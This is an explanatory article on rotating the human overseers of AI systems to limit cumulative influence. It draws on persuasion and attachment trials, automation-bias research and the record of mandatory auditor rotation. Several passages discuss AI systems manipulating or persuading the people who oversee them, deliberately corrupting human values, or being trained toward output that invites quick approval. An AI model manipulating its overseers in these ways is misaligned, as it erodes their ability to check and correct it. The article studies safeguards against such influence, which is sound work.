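# Rotating human overseers to limit cumulative influence from AI systems

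## What rotating AI overseers means and where the idea comes from

Rotation of AI overseers is a proposed safeguard in which an organisation replaces the people who supervise an AI system on a schedule, or after a set amount of contact with the system, whether or not anyone has found fault with their work. The concern is that someone who checks the same system's output every day for two years may come to trust it more than its record warrants, start judging cases the way it does, or lose the skill to notice its errors. Older institutions have faced similar concerns. Some countries require companies to change their auditors, some intelligence agencies move analysts between desks, and a jury disbands after its trial. The idea is new for AI, and much of the evidence for and against it comes from those older settings.

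### Who oversees AI systems

An overseer is a person whose job is to judge, approve, correct or report on what an AI system does. Raters score or compare a system's answers, and developers use the results in training. Approvers permit or refuse the actions of an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out a task in many steps. Outside evaluators test a system for a limited period, often before its release. Board members and governance committees decide whether and where an organisation uses a system, and they learn about it mostly through reports.

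Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would not call all of these people overseers. They reserve the word "control" for what operators do before or during a system's work to prevent failures, which includes the approver's role. They use "oversight" for review after the fact, policy and governance, and exercises such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The distinction matters for drafting a legal duty, but for influence it matters more how close a person is to the system, and people in either control or oversight roles can be close to it.

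*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common taxonomy that ranks overseers roughly as follows: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in when something exceptional happens, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. A hospital can have all three at once. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist checks the system's outputs and overrides one that would put a patient at risk, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the false positives and false negatives, and a governance committee may limit the system to certain groups of patients. The radiologist works with the system all day, while a committee member may never see one of its outputs.

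People who approve AI agents' actions probably have the most concentrated contact with AI of any overseers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approvers having to follow an agent's plan, tool choices, written reasoning and intermediate outputs, which all arrive faster than anyone can properly read them. The approver is often also the user who wants the task finished, and so benefits from the work they supervise. Evaluators have intense but short contact. Raters are harder to classify, because one may score a single model all year while another scores a few answers from each of many models. Job titles are therefore only a rough guide to exposure, and an employer who wanted to limit exposure would have to measure it for each person.

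The failures that Manheim and Homewood list for each kind of supervision fit this picture fairly well. For people in the loop, they list alert fatigue, boredom, routinisation and declining skill. For red teams and audits before deployment, they list failures of imagination and a tendency to test whatever is easy to test. Long service obviously worsens the approver's problems, but it is much less clear that it worsens the red team's.

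### Cumulative influence and the forms of rotation

Cumulative influence is a change in an overseer's judgement that is caused by the AI system they oversee and grows with exposure to it. This excludes influence that doesn't depend on past exposure. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. A wrong answer could mislead a dermatologist as badly on her first day with the tool as in her third year, so rotation would not help against this kind of influence.

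The definition also covers useful learning. An overseer who learns over many months where a system tends to fail has changed her judgement because of the system, and the change grows with exposure. Expertise and undue trust build up through the same hours of contact, so a rule that limits those hours cannot prevent undue trust without also limiting expertise.

The most extreme form of harmful influence is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests or views of the party they oversee. Capture can happen without a bribe or bad faith. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) uses "cognitive capture" to describe regulators adopting the assumptions or blind spots of the firms they regulate, and gives this as a reason regulators rotate staff.

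Rotation comes in several forms. A term limit caps an overseer's tenure, which is how long she has held her post. Scheduled reassignment moves overseers between posts at fixed dates, so an approver might watch one agent until June and then another. In one-off service, people judge one case or a few and then leave, as jurors do, which keeps tenure close to zero. A cooling-off period is the time a former overseer must wait before returning to a post. It supports the other forms of rotation by preventing an overseer from, for example, getting around a term limit by leaving for a few days and starting a new term.

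All of these follow the calendar or a count of exposure, unlike removal for poor performance. The argument for a schedule is that the problem is hard to see as it develops. An overseer whose standards have shifted judges her own work by the shifted standards, and her manager may see only a steady rate of approvals, which a well-behaved system would also produce.

Shift changes resemble rotation, but they address tiredness rather than cumulative exposure to an AI system. An approver who has clicked through permission requests since the morning stops reading them closely, an effect known as approval fatigue, and recovers with rest. A night's rest won't restore standards that have slipped over eight months. If the same four people staff a control room in eight-hour shifts, the schedule deals with tiredness, but each person keeps accumulating exposure year after year. Mitchell and colleagues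 list shifts and rotations as separate measures, although they intend their proposed rotation of agent users to help against fatigue as well as prolonged exposure.

### From resetting the machine to replacing the person

An early proposal in the AI literature was to reset the AI rather than rotate the people overseeing it. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered how people might safely use an "oracle", an AI confined to answering questions. A capable enough oracle could still use its conversations to influence the person questioning it. They would forbid long undirected conversations with the oracle. They also report the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion to reset it after each answer, so that it carries nothing into the next exchange.

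When a person and an AI system deal with each other every day, the system can gather information about what persuades that person, and the person picks up habits of trust and half-remembered arguments. Resetting the system erases the information it has gathered, while replacing the person brings in an overseer who hasn't picked up those habits and arguments.

Rotating overseers and clearing the system's memory each leave a gap when used alone. A system with no memory that flatters everyone a little will flatter the same overseer a little on each of five hundred days, and she will remember those days. If the overseer is replaced but the system keeps records of its dealings with her predecessor, the system starts with a history that the new overseer lacks. The 2026 work on collusion deals mostly with the AI agents rather than their human overseers. Its counterpart to staff rotation is to change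 an agent's model version, interaction partners or oversight configuration, in order to break up the stable relations that collusion between agents needs.

In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI risk, raised two problems on the human side of that risk. One concerns AI systems that try to help people. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, and an adversary can construct inputs that make them fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. A helpful AI might give people power so quickly, or put them in such new situations, that their moral development could not keep up. It might offer them pleasures they cannot resist, such as stronger versions of video games or social media. By trying to find out what people most want, it would in effect be searching for inputs that make their values fail. And if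 people asked it for moral arguments, it might give them wrong but extremely persuasive ones without trying to deceive them.

His other problem is AI systems that corrupt values on purpose. In a world of many AIs with different owners, each owner gains by shifting other people's values in his own favour. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence. A manipulator can check whether the target now holds the desired view or acts in the desired way, which gives an AI a clear measure of success to practise against. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. Cutting off all outside contact would work as a defence, but it would sacrifice the person's own moral growth. His *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) still lists intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI among the problems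 that researchers, funders and policymakers may need to understand better.

Paul Christiano, a researcher working on how to make AI systems try to do what their operators want, replied in the comments. He agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. But he doubted how much could be learned from the comparison with machine-learning security, since the available remedies seemed quite different to him. He described the remaining disagreement as a mild one about which problems would benefit most from extra work, and said his own advantage lay elsewhere. Another participant raised the more basic objection that people can reason explicitly, and should therefore notice when they are applying a quick intuition to an unfamiliar situation. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but said that they sometimes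 err in the same direction, and that the check seemed unlikely to hold against an AI pushing much harder than any human persuader. This matters for rotation because overseers who could reliably notice their own drift would not need to be replaced on a schedule.

In a related discussion, Christiano drew a distinction that limits what rotation can do. His proposed method of training AI involves both people who train the system to reason acceptably and the users whom the finished system serves. He wanted the trainers to be better prepared, and to be used in ways that would tolerate the weaknesses preparation could not remove. Rotation would be one such way, though he did not propose it there. Highly trained supervisors cannot stand in for the users, because the system is supposed to serve the users' own wishes. Even an organisation that replaces its approvers every six months cannot replace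 its customers, still less the public, when their values begin to shift.

Rotation could therefore help with some of Dai's examples more than others. It is most promising where an overseer slowly becomes attached to a system's companionship or opinions. No term limit would be short enough to guard against a single argument that convinces at first hearing, and a technology that changes what everyone wants would also change what the replacement overseers want.

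### What has to be true for rotation to work

Rotating overseers reduces cumulative influence only if the influence grows with a person's exposure to the AI, leaves when that person does, and has not already affected the replacement. Whether each condition holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between raters and approvers or between models.

How much a term limit helps depends on how influence grows with exposure. If influence starts at zero and rises in a straight line, a twelve-month limit holds the average over time to the level a person reaches after six months, however many years the system stays in service. If most of the change happens in the first week, the same limit leaves an influenced person in the post for fifty-one weeks out of fifty-two. Newcomers may also be the easiest to sway and may grow more sceptical as they see the system fail, in which case each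 rotation would replace a more sceptical overseer with a more credulous one.

Whether an AI system's influence leaves with the departing overseer depends largely on the handover, the passing of knowledge, records and habits to a successor. The successor needs to know which of the system's outputs have caused trouble, but she may also receive her predecessor's conviction that a certain class of warnings is safe to ignore. Influence on the departing overseer that reaches the successor through the handover is called inherited influence. The AI system can also preserve this influence. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which developers treat users' approvals as signs of success and train on them, tired or disengaged users approve quickly, and the system comes to produce confident, easily skimmed output that invites more quick approval. After such training, the successor has to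 judge a model partly shaped by her predecessor's lax standard.

The remaining requirement, a replacement who arrives without the influence, can be hard to meet because a candidate may have used the same model, or a closely related one, every day for years. Shared drift is a change in judgement common to serving overseers and their possible replacements. Where it is large, rotation replaces one influenced person with another. Dai raised the extreme case when he warned that real humans could all be corrupted in the same direction.

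An organisation could examine all three by planting errors in a system's output and testing whether overseers catch them. Comparing catch rates at different lengths of tenure would show whether judgement worsens with exposure, provided the errors were equally hard to catch and fatigue did not distort the results. Comparing successors who received a full handover with others who received only the records would give some idea of what the handover transmits. Shared drift is the hardest to measure because the comparison needs competent people who have had little to do with AI, and they are becoming difficult to find.

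## How an AI system's influence on a person changes with exposure

Rotation can only help against influence that builds up while a person holds the post. To test whether influence builds up, researchers have to measure the same people more than once as they repeatedly use an AI system. Several trials published in 2025 and 2026 did this, but their participants were members of the public who chatted with an AI. With one small exception, they were not asked to check its work, so the results apply to overseers only by analogy.

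*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these trials. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a version of the language model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the model's replies invited friendship by adding or subtracting measured amounts of a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations, while it produced text. This gave them five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm, humorous and inclined to claim experiences of its own. A written instruction to be friendly would have been less reliable, because users can often override one in conversation.

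Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant a topic, either their own emotional life or UK policy, and randomized whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the four-week trial or the single session, so comparisons between these groups are weaker evidence than comparisons within either group.

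### Shifted beliefs

A single conversation with an AI can change a person's opinion substantially. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

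Rotation would not prevent an AI system from persuading an overseer in their first conversation, because a replacement would be as open to persuasion as her predecessor was. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of a system with aims of its own. Frequent rotation would give such a system more first conversations, but the system would also have to persuade each new overseer.

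Limiting the length and speed of the system's messages looks more useful here. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. They attribute most of the AI's usual advantage to how much information it can produce in a short time. An organisation could impose a similar limit on what an AI agent writes to its approver, although some approvers need to see a long plan in full.

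These experiments measured the effect of individual conversations, so they cannot show whether influence builds up over repeated conversations. There are reasons to think it might. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeating an answer can change how credible it seems, and that a request can become more persuasive once trust has developed. They present these as mechanisms to investigate and warn against treating repeated use as harmful in itself.

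Kirk and colleagues found some evidence that one belief shifted only with repeated exposure. After four weeks, people who had talked with warmer versions of the model were more inclined to think that AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings, scoring 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had talked with colder versions. Among people who had only one session, the gap a month later was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The model's manner was enough to shift this belief without any attempt to persuade people of it. An overseer's impression that an agent "is usually careful" probably forms in a similar way, from how its work looks day after day, and a term limit might keep such a belief from building up. However, the researchers measured the belief only once in each study, so it is unclear whether it was still growing in the fourth week or had levelled off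 in the second.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a three-week trial. The trial assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it every other day. The sycophantic group's certainty in their views stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, although it should have risen steadily if the effect of affirmation accumulated. Their certainty did not differ significantly from the neutral group's, and they scored no lower on intellectual humility. Working with an agreeable system may therefore harden an overseer's opinions less than expected, at least over a few weeks. The result has less bearing on whether an overseer gradually adopts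 the system's opinions, since a sycophantic AI mostly gives people back their own.

### Trust and attachment

Trust and attachment can move in different directions. In the four-week trial, people's liking for the friendlier models wore off while signs of attachment to them grew. The table gives Kirk and colleagues' main results, all on 100-point scales.

| What participants rated | Warmer versions compared with colder ones, averaged over the month | Change over the four weeks |
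| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | The comparison stayed stable |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher | Rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points higher | Fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions |
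| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 points higher | Settled within the first week |

Kirk and colleagues call the sadness "separation distress", and it is the result that looks most like cumulative influence. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. Some of it may be a reaction to the ending, which people with much shorter exposure might also have had. The largest effect in the table, on whether people saw the AI as a friend or a tool, had fully appeared by the first weekly survey, after five short conversations. A six-month term limit would not prevent an effect that forms this quickly.

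The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, they offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took a little extra time, and 44% accepted. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. Responses varied considerably between people. About 23% of participants grew sadder at the end of each week's conversations while liking the AI less. The researchers estimate that one additional person falls into this group for every 23 who talk with a warmer version instead of a colder one. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

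An overseer affected in this way might keep giving the system the same ratings for helpfulness, so a manager who looked at them would see nothing wrong. But she might be reluctant to recommend that her employer withdraw the system, because she would miss it. Kirk and colleagues did not test any decision of that kind.

Other trials differ from theirs in the direction of change. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. Closeness to the model and its perceived competence and usefulness all rose from session to session. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings of helpfulness fell over the month when people discussed emotional topics, compared with when they discussed policy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt slightly more understood by the AI as the weeks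 went on, whereas feeling understood declined in the four-week trial. The models, scales and topics all differed, and the rise in the five-day trial could reverse with longer exposure. Akbulut and colleagues also analysed only the people who finished all five sessions, and people who disliked the chatbot were presumably more likely to drop out. For now it seems safest to assume that the effect of exposure differs from system to system.

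The evidence on how advice-seeking changes over time is somewhat clearer. In the trial of sycophantic AI, participants normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. The sycophantic version weakened that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral version. The shift appeared early and lasted through all three weeks without obviously growing. It happened largely because participants felt understood, and greater certainty did not explain it.

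In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) saw a shift toward choosing AI both after one conversation and after a month. In two of their experiments, people spent five minutes telling either an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked with a person. In a month-long study run with OpenAI, they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. They asked about this only at the start and the end, so the whole increase could have happened in the first few days.

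The breakdown by topic matters more for oversight. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned to personal conversations, but went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned to non-personal topics, so a month of daily use had no visible effect on the second group. An approver who reads file paths and purchase orders all day has almost entirely non-personal contact with the system, so she may be much less likely to become attached to it than the companionship studies suggest. A rater who scores a chatbot's emotional support has more reason to worry.

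*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports on the same 981-person trial. It detected no significant effect of the assigned topic, or of typing versus talking, on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT every day, so comparing the groups would not reveal an effect they all shared. People who chose to use it more had worse outcomes, but the trial did not assign amounts of use, and lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often. The lack of a detected effect on dependence is compatible with the shift in preference that Shi and colleagues report, since a person can become more willing to confide in an AI without depending on it. Both findings come from the same participants, so neither independently confirms the other.

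These trials give little support for resetting the AI system instead of replacing the person. Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chat history after each conversation, and people still came to feel more understood. Akbulut and colleagues compared a model that remembered earlier sessions with one that did not, and people grew closer to both at about the same rate. In the four-week trial, memory had no effect on most outcomes, although it made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend. The cumulative effect seems to come mainly from changes in the people. However, the models in these trials were not using their memory to manipulate people, and a system that did might influence them much more.

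### Habitual approval

Trust matters to oversight mainly because an overseer who trusts a system may stop checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to overlook what it misses, because the system is usually right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, describes older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. Error rates reached about 55% in scenarios where the pilots had enough information to catch the mistake. Their professional training evidently did not prevent these errors. The figure does not show whether the pilots had been more alert in their first month with such systems.

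The article argues that people defer to an AI system more as they use it. In its example, a radiologist working with a very accurate AI has drifted by the hundredth scan from evaluating the image to confirming the AI's answer. The example is plausible, but the article offers no measurements to support it.

Some decline in checking would be reasonable even for a careful overseer. Suppose she starts out treating every error rate as equally likely. After *n* correct outputs in a row, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 8% after ten outputs and 1% after a hundred. Most of the fall comes early, and it depends on how many outputs she has judged rather than how long she has served. An approver who handles a hundred requests a day could reach the 1% figure on her first day, while a committee member who reads two reports a month would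 need more than four years. If overseers' actual checking declines in roughly the same way, a new approver would soon be about as relaxed as the one she replaced. Planted errors might work better than rotation in such a job, because they interrupt the run of correct outputs that makes checking seem pointless.

The calculation assumes that the overseer checks each output. If she has stopped reading them closely, the system's record will look clean to her whether or not it is, and her confidence in it will keep rising without evidence. This may be the more worrying case. A new overseer who still reads everything could then find errors that she approved.

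Evidence is mixed on whether people become more willing to act on an AI's advice as they use it more. Akbulut and colleagues found that willingness to take the model's advice rose slightly with each of the five sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase over three weeks in people's intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. In that study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot had stronger intentions throughout, so the chatbot's style made more difference than the length of exposure.

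Only Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people would accept bad output. After the fifth session, participants had to supply alternative uses for a household item with help from the AI, which included some impossible suggestions. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. People who had spent the week with a personalised model accepted about as many impossible suggestions as people who had used an ordinary one. This comparison concerns personalisation and can't show whether exposure changed how many suggestions people accepted, because participants took the test only after five sessions.

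The biggest gap in the evidence is probably the lack of repeated tests like this one. Most of the outcomes in these trials are ratings, which are a poor substitute for measuring whether participants catch errors. A participant could rate a system's helpfulness at 70 in both the first and fourth weeks, despite having read every answer closely in the first week and skimmed them all in the fourth. The skimming is much worse for an employer, but the ratings would not reveal it.

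Researchers who run repeated tests would also have to rule out tiredness, which is easy to mistake for habit. They could test people at the same point in their shift, after different lengths of time in the job.

### Loss of skill

An overseer can also lose the ability to check a system even if she remains as suspicious of it as ever. The World Economic Forum's article argues that people stay competent through practice, and that an AI system takes over the work that used to provide it. In the article's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and drafts none herself may eventually lose her feel for when a clause is missing, which is harder to notice than a wrong clause. Each task she hands to the system leaves her slightly less able to supervise the next one. The article again presents an argument without data of its own.

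If the argument is right, skill loss should be slow and should continue for as long as the practice is missing. A term limit therefore suits skill loss better than it suits a first impression or a persuasive conversation. But the harmful exposure here is time spent away from unaided work, whichever AI system fills that time. Moving the lawyer from one contract-drafting system to a competitor's would not help, because she needs a post in which she drafts contracts herself again.

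An overseer might not need to leave the role. The article points out that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and recommends that organisations require similar practice of people who work with AI. An employer could have overseers handle a share of cases unaided every week. That would probably cost less than replacing them, and would show whether their skills were slipping.

A decline in an overseer's unaided performance is hard to attribute to the AI. It can happen because she is out of practice, the cases left for humans have become harder, or her employer has given her more of them. A fair test would measure how professionals perform without AI on matched cases before and after a period of routine use, and compare them with colleagues who never had the system. If the decline appeared within weeks and then stopped, rotating overseers only after a long term would be too late to prevent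 it.

In some fields the system's skill will also change faster than the overseer's. According to a World Economic Forum article, human experts with doctorates answer about 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of advanced physics, chemistry and biology. When the test came out in late 2023, the best result with GPT-4 was 39%, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. The comparison is imperfect, according to the article. Even so, an overseer who lost none of her skills could find after three years that she can no longer judge the system's work. Rotation cannot remove this limit on human checking, because her replacement would have the same difficulty.

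### Whether influence fades after contact ends

A cooling-off period assumes that influence wears off once a person stops working with the system. The trials provide very little evidence about this, because most of them took their final measurements when contact ended. Hackenburg et al. asked for opinions as soon as the conversation was over. Ibrahim et al., Akbulut et al. and Shi et al. questioned people at the end of the study period.

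Kirk and colleagues measured interest in future AI companionship after a delay only among people who had a single session. A month after that session, those who had talked with a warmer model were not significantly more interested than those who had talked with a colder one. The difference was 1.3 points, compared with 5.8 points among people who had just finished four weeks of conversations. The researchers did not ask the single-session group about companionship immediately after their conversation, so it is unclear whether one session had an effect that faded or had no effect at all.

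Timing also weakens the comparison between the two groups. The four-week participants answered on their last day of contact with the AI, and the single-session participants answered after a month away. Their answers could differ because one group had twenty conversations and the other had one, or because the single-session group had a month to forget. The same problem affects the results on AI consciousness. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to question the four-week group again after a month without the AI.

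The effects of the four channels may well fade at different rates. Sadness at losing a daily conversation partner could pass within weeks. Skill is unlikely to return with time alone, and a former overseer who spends six months on leave may come back less able to check the system than when she left. Trust built on a long record of correct outputs may hardly fade until she sees the system fail. Leaving the post also doesn't end all contact with AI, and a cooling-off period is of little use if she keeps using the same model at home. A third of the participants in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before it began, mostly through general-purpose assistants.

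An employer could collect the missing evidence fairly cheaply by giving departing overseers a set of outputs with planted errors on their last day, and comparable sets one, three and six months later. If they went back to catching the same share of errors as in their first weeks in the job, the employer would know roughly how long the cooling-off period should be. If only those who had gone back to doing the work by hand recovered, it would know that this practice mattered more than time away from the AI system.

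## What mandatory auditor rotation has shown

Auditing has a much longer record of replacing people on a schedule than the trials of AI influence, which lasted weeks and replaced no one. An auditor checks a company's accounts and reports publicly on whether they contain serious errors. Many countries limit how many years one auditor may audit the same company, and researchers have compared audits before and after the forced changes. They have found some benefits, but these are smaller and less consistent than one would expect from the case for rotation.

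### Why regulators rotate auditors

The company under audit pays the auditor, and its managers have a large say in whether to keep her. If she insists on an unwelcome correction, she may lose years of fees. Lennox (2014), in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, gives a simple example. An auditor who expects to earn $10 a year from a client for ten years has $100 to lose by annoying its managers. If the rules will end the engagement after five years, she has only $50 to lose, so the limit reduces the managers' leverage over her even before she has to leave.

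Familiarity is a separate problem that would remain even if someone else paid the auditor. An auditor who has dealt with the same finance director for eight years may start to accept his explanations without checking them. She may also repeat the previous year's tests, which lets managers learn where she looks and hide a problem elsewhere. A successor has no history with the managers and may notice what she missed. Researchers call this the fresh-look effect. Expecting a successor can also improve an auditor's work, because she would be embarrassed if someone else found her mistakes.

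Regulators can require a company to change its audit partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit and answers for it, or its whole audit firm. When only the partner rotates, a colleague from the same firm takes over, and most of the team, the working papers and the firm's methods stay the same. When the firm rotates, a new team takes over. Partner rotation loses less knowledge, but the firm keeps its income from the client. The junior staff who do much of the checking also stay, and they may know the client's managers as well as the previous partner did.

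Both kinds of rotation have drawbacks. A new auditor knows less about the client, and an auditor who can stay only five years has less reason to learn its business. In the final year, the auditor may lose interest, or the firm may move its best people to clients it can keep. Lennox calls this a "lame duck" effect. It works against the embarrassment effect, and theory alone cannot show which is stronger.

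### The rules and their reversals

In the 1970s, the professional body for accountants in the United States introduced partner rotation every seven years, according to Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025) in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality*. Congress tightened the limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit may now serve a client for five years and must then stay away for another five.

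The Act also ordered a study of firm rotation. The General Accounting Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, reported in 2003 that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the cost of changing firms and the knowledge that would not pass to the new firm. It added that regulators would need several years of experience with the new law before judging whether to go further. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to supervise auditors, raised the idea again in 2011. It dropped the idea in early 2014 under political pressure, as Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) recount in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*.

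The European Union, by contrast, limits how long audit firms may serve, as well as partners. In 2010 the European Commission argued that familiarity remained a threat even where partners rotated regularly, and it first proposed a six-year limit on firms. The EU adopted a weaker regulation in 2014, which Federsel (2024) describes in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*. An audit firm may serve a listed company or other "public-interest entity" for ten years and must then wait four years before returning. Member states may set a shorter limit. They may also extend it to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Partners may serve for seven years and must then wait three.

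Several countries had already tried firm rotation and abandoned it. Canada dropped it for banks in 1991, Spain in 1995, Austria in 2004 and South Korea in 2009. Singapore suspended its rule for local banks in 2008. Lennox finds the official reasons unconvincing. Spain's regulator cited the cost of training new audit teams and said the rule had already achieved its main aim of more competition, but did not mention audit quality. Singapore's officials thought changing auditors would cost too much during the financial crisis, but audit quality matters no less in a crisis, when companies fail and bad audits come to light. These reversals show that governments doubted the policy was worth its cost, but they are poor evidence on whether it improved audits.

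### How researchers judge an audit

Outsiders cannot easily tell a good audit from a bad one. Accurate accounts may mean that the auditor caught every error, or that honest managers made none. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, most commonly unusual accruals.

Accruals are the entries in a company's accounts that make its reported profit differ from the cash it received and paid. A sale on credit, for example, counts as income before the customer pays. Many accruals depend on managers' estimates, which gives managers room to flatter the results. Researchers predict what a company's accruals should have been and treat a large deviation as a sign of manipulation, which a good auditor would have curbed. Horton and colleagues use a simple version for one of their measures:

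abnormal accruals = | *WC*ₜ − *WC*ₜ₋₁ × (*S*ₜ / *S*ₜ₋₁) |

Here *WC* is working capital excluding cash, short-term investments and short-term debt, *S* is sales and *t* is the year. The researchers also divide by the company's total assets to compare companies of different sizes. If working capital was 100 last year and sales have grown by 10%, the predicted figure is 110, so an actual figure of 130 leaves 20 unexplained.

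The unexplained 20 might be manipulation, or it might be stock that the company bought for a new product. Even a perfect measure of manipulation would reflect the managers' honesty as well as the auditor's work. Lennox points out that an auditor who distrusts a client's managers has reason to test more, so companies with some of the worst accounts may get some of the most thorough audits.

The other common measures have different weaknesses.

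| Measure | What researchers take as a sign of good auditing | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published | Fewer errors that need correcting later | A rise may mean that a new auditor is finding her predecessor's errors |
| Going-concern warnings, which say that a company may not survive | More warnings for companies in real distress | An overcautious auditor also issues more warnings, and healthy companies provide no test |
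| Inspection findings | Inspectors find fewer faults in the audit | Inspectors cannot examine every audit, and their findings depend on what they look for |
| Audit adjustments, which correct the accounts before publication | The auditor catches and corrects more errors | Worse draft accounts also lead to more adjustments |
| Share prices | Prices follow reported profits more closely | Investors may trust an auditor who does not deserve it |

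Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans examined US companies whose changes of audit partner they could identify from correspondence with the securities regulator. After a change of partner, misstatements were no more common, but companies discovered and announced more of them. The new partners were probably finding old mistakes, so a rise in restatement announcements after a rotation does not by itself show that new partners do worse work.

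A manager who counts the AI errors that human overseers report faces a similar problem. If reports double after a new approver starts, the approver may be more alert than her predecessor, or the system may have become less reliable that month.

### Why voluntary changes say little about forced ones

Much of the older research compared auditors with short and long tenure at a time when companies could change auditors whenever they liked. Some companies dismiss an auditor for refusing to approve doubtful accounts, then look for one who will approve them. Auditors also resign from clients whose accounts they distrust. In both cases, the new auditor starts with a client whose accounts are more likely to be poor, so poor accounts are associated with short tenure even if being new has no effect on an auditor's work.

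The law sets the date of a forced change, regardless of the condition of the accounts. Because the auditor knows in advance which year will be her last, she may slack off, or may tidy up before her successor arrives. An auditor whom a client dismisses without warning has no time to do either.

Voluntary changes remain common even under mandatory rotation. Biswas and colleagues counted 9,408 changes of audit partner among Australian listed companies between 2004 and 2023. The five-year limit forced only 17% of them. Another 55% were earlier changes within the same firm, and the remaining 28% happened because the company changed its audit firm. A researcher who treated all of these as mandatory rotation would mostly be studying changes that the limit didn't force. An employer assessing rotation of AI overseers would likewise have to separate overseers who reached their limit from those who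 quit early, perhaps because they disliked the system.

### Changing the partner

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, draws on unusually good data about forced changes of partner. US companies did not publish partners' names at the time, but the PCAOB gave the researchers access to its confidential records. According to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor, the sample included 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner rotations between 2008 and 2014. The researchers looked at accruals, restatements, weaknesses in companies' financial controls and faults found by inspectors.

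On average, they found no decline in audit quality as partners approached the five-year limit and little sign that new partners brought a fresh look. However, companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a rotation, which fits what Laurion and colleagues found. Audit hours rose after a mandatory rotation and then fell over the new partner's term, while fees fell and then rose. Audit firms also had incoming partners "shadow" the outgoing ones before taking over, which probably reduced the disruption but may also have reduced the fresh look.

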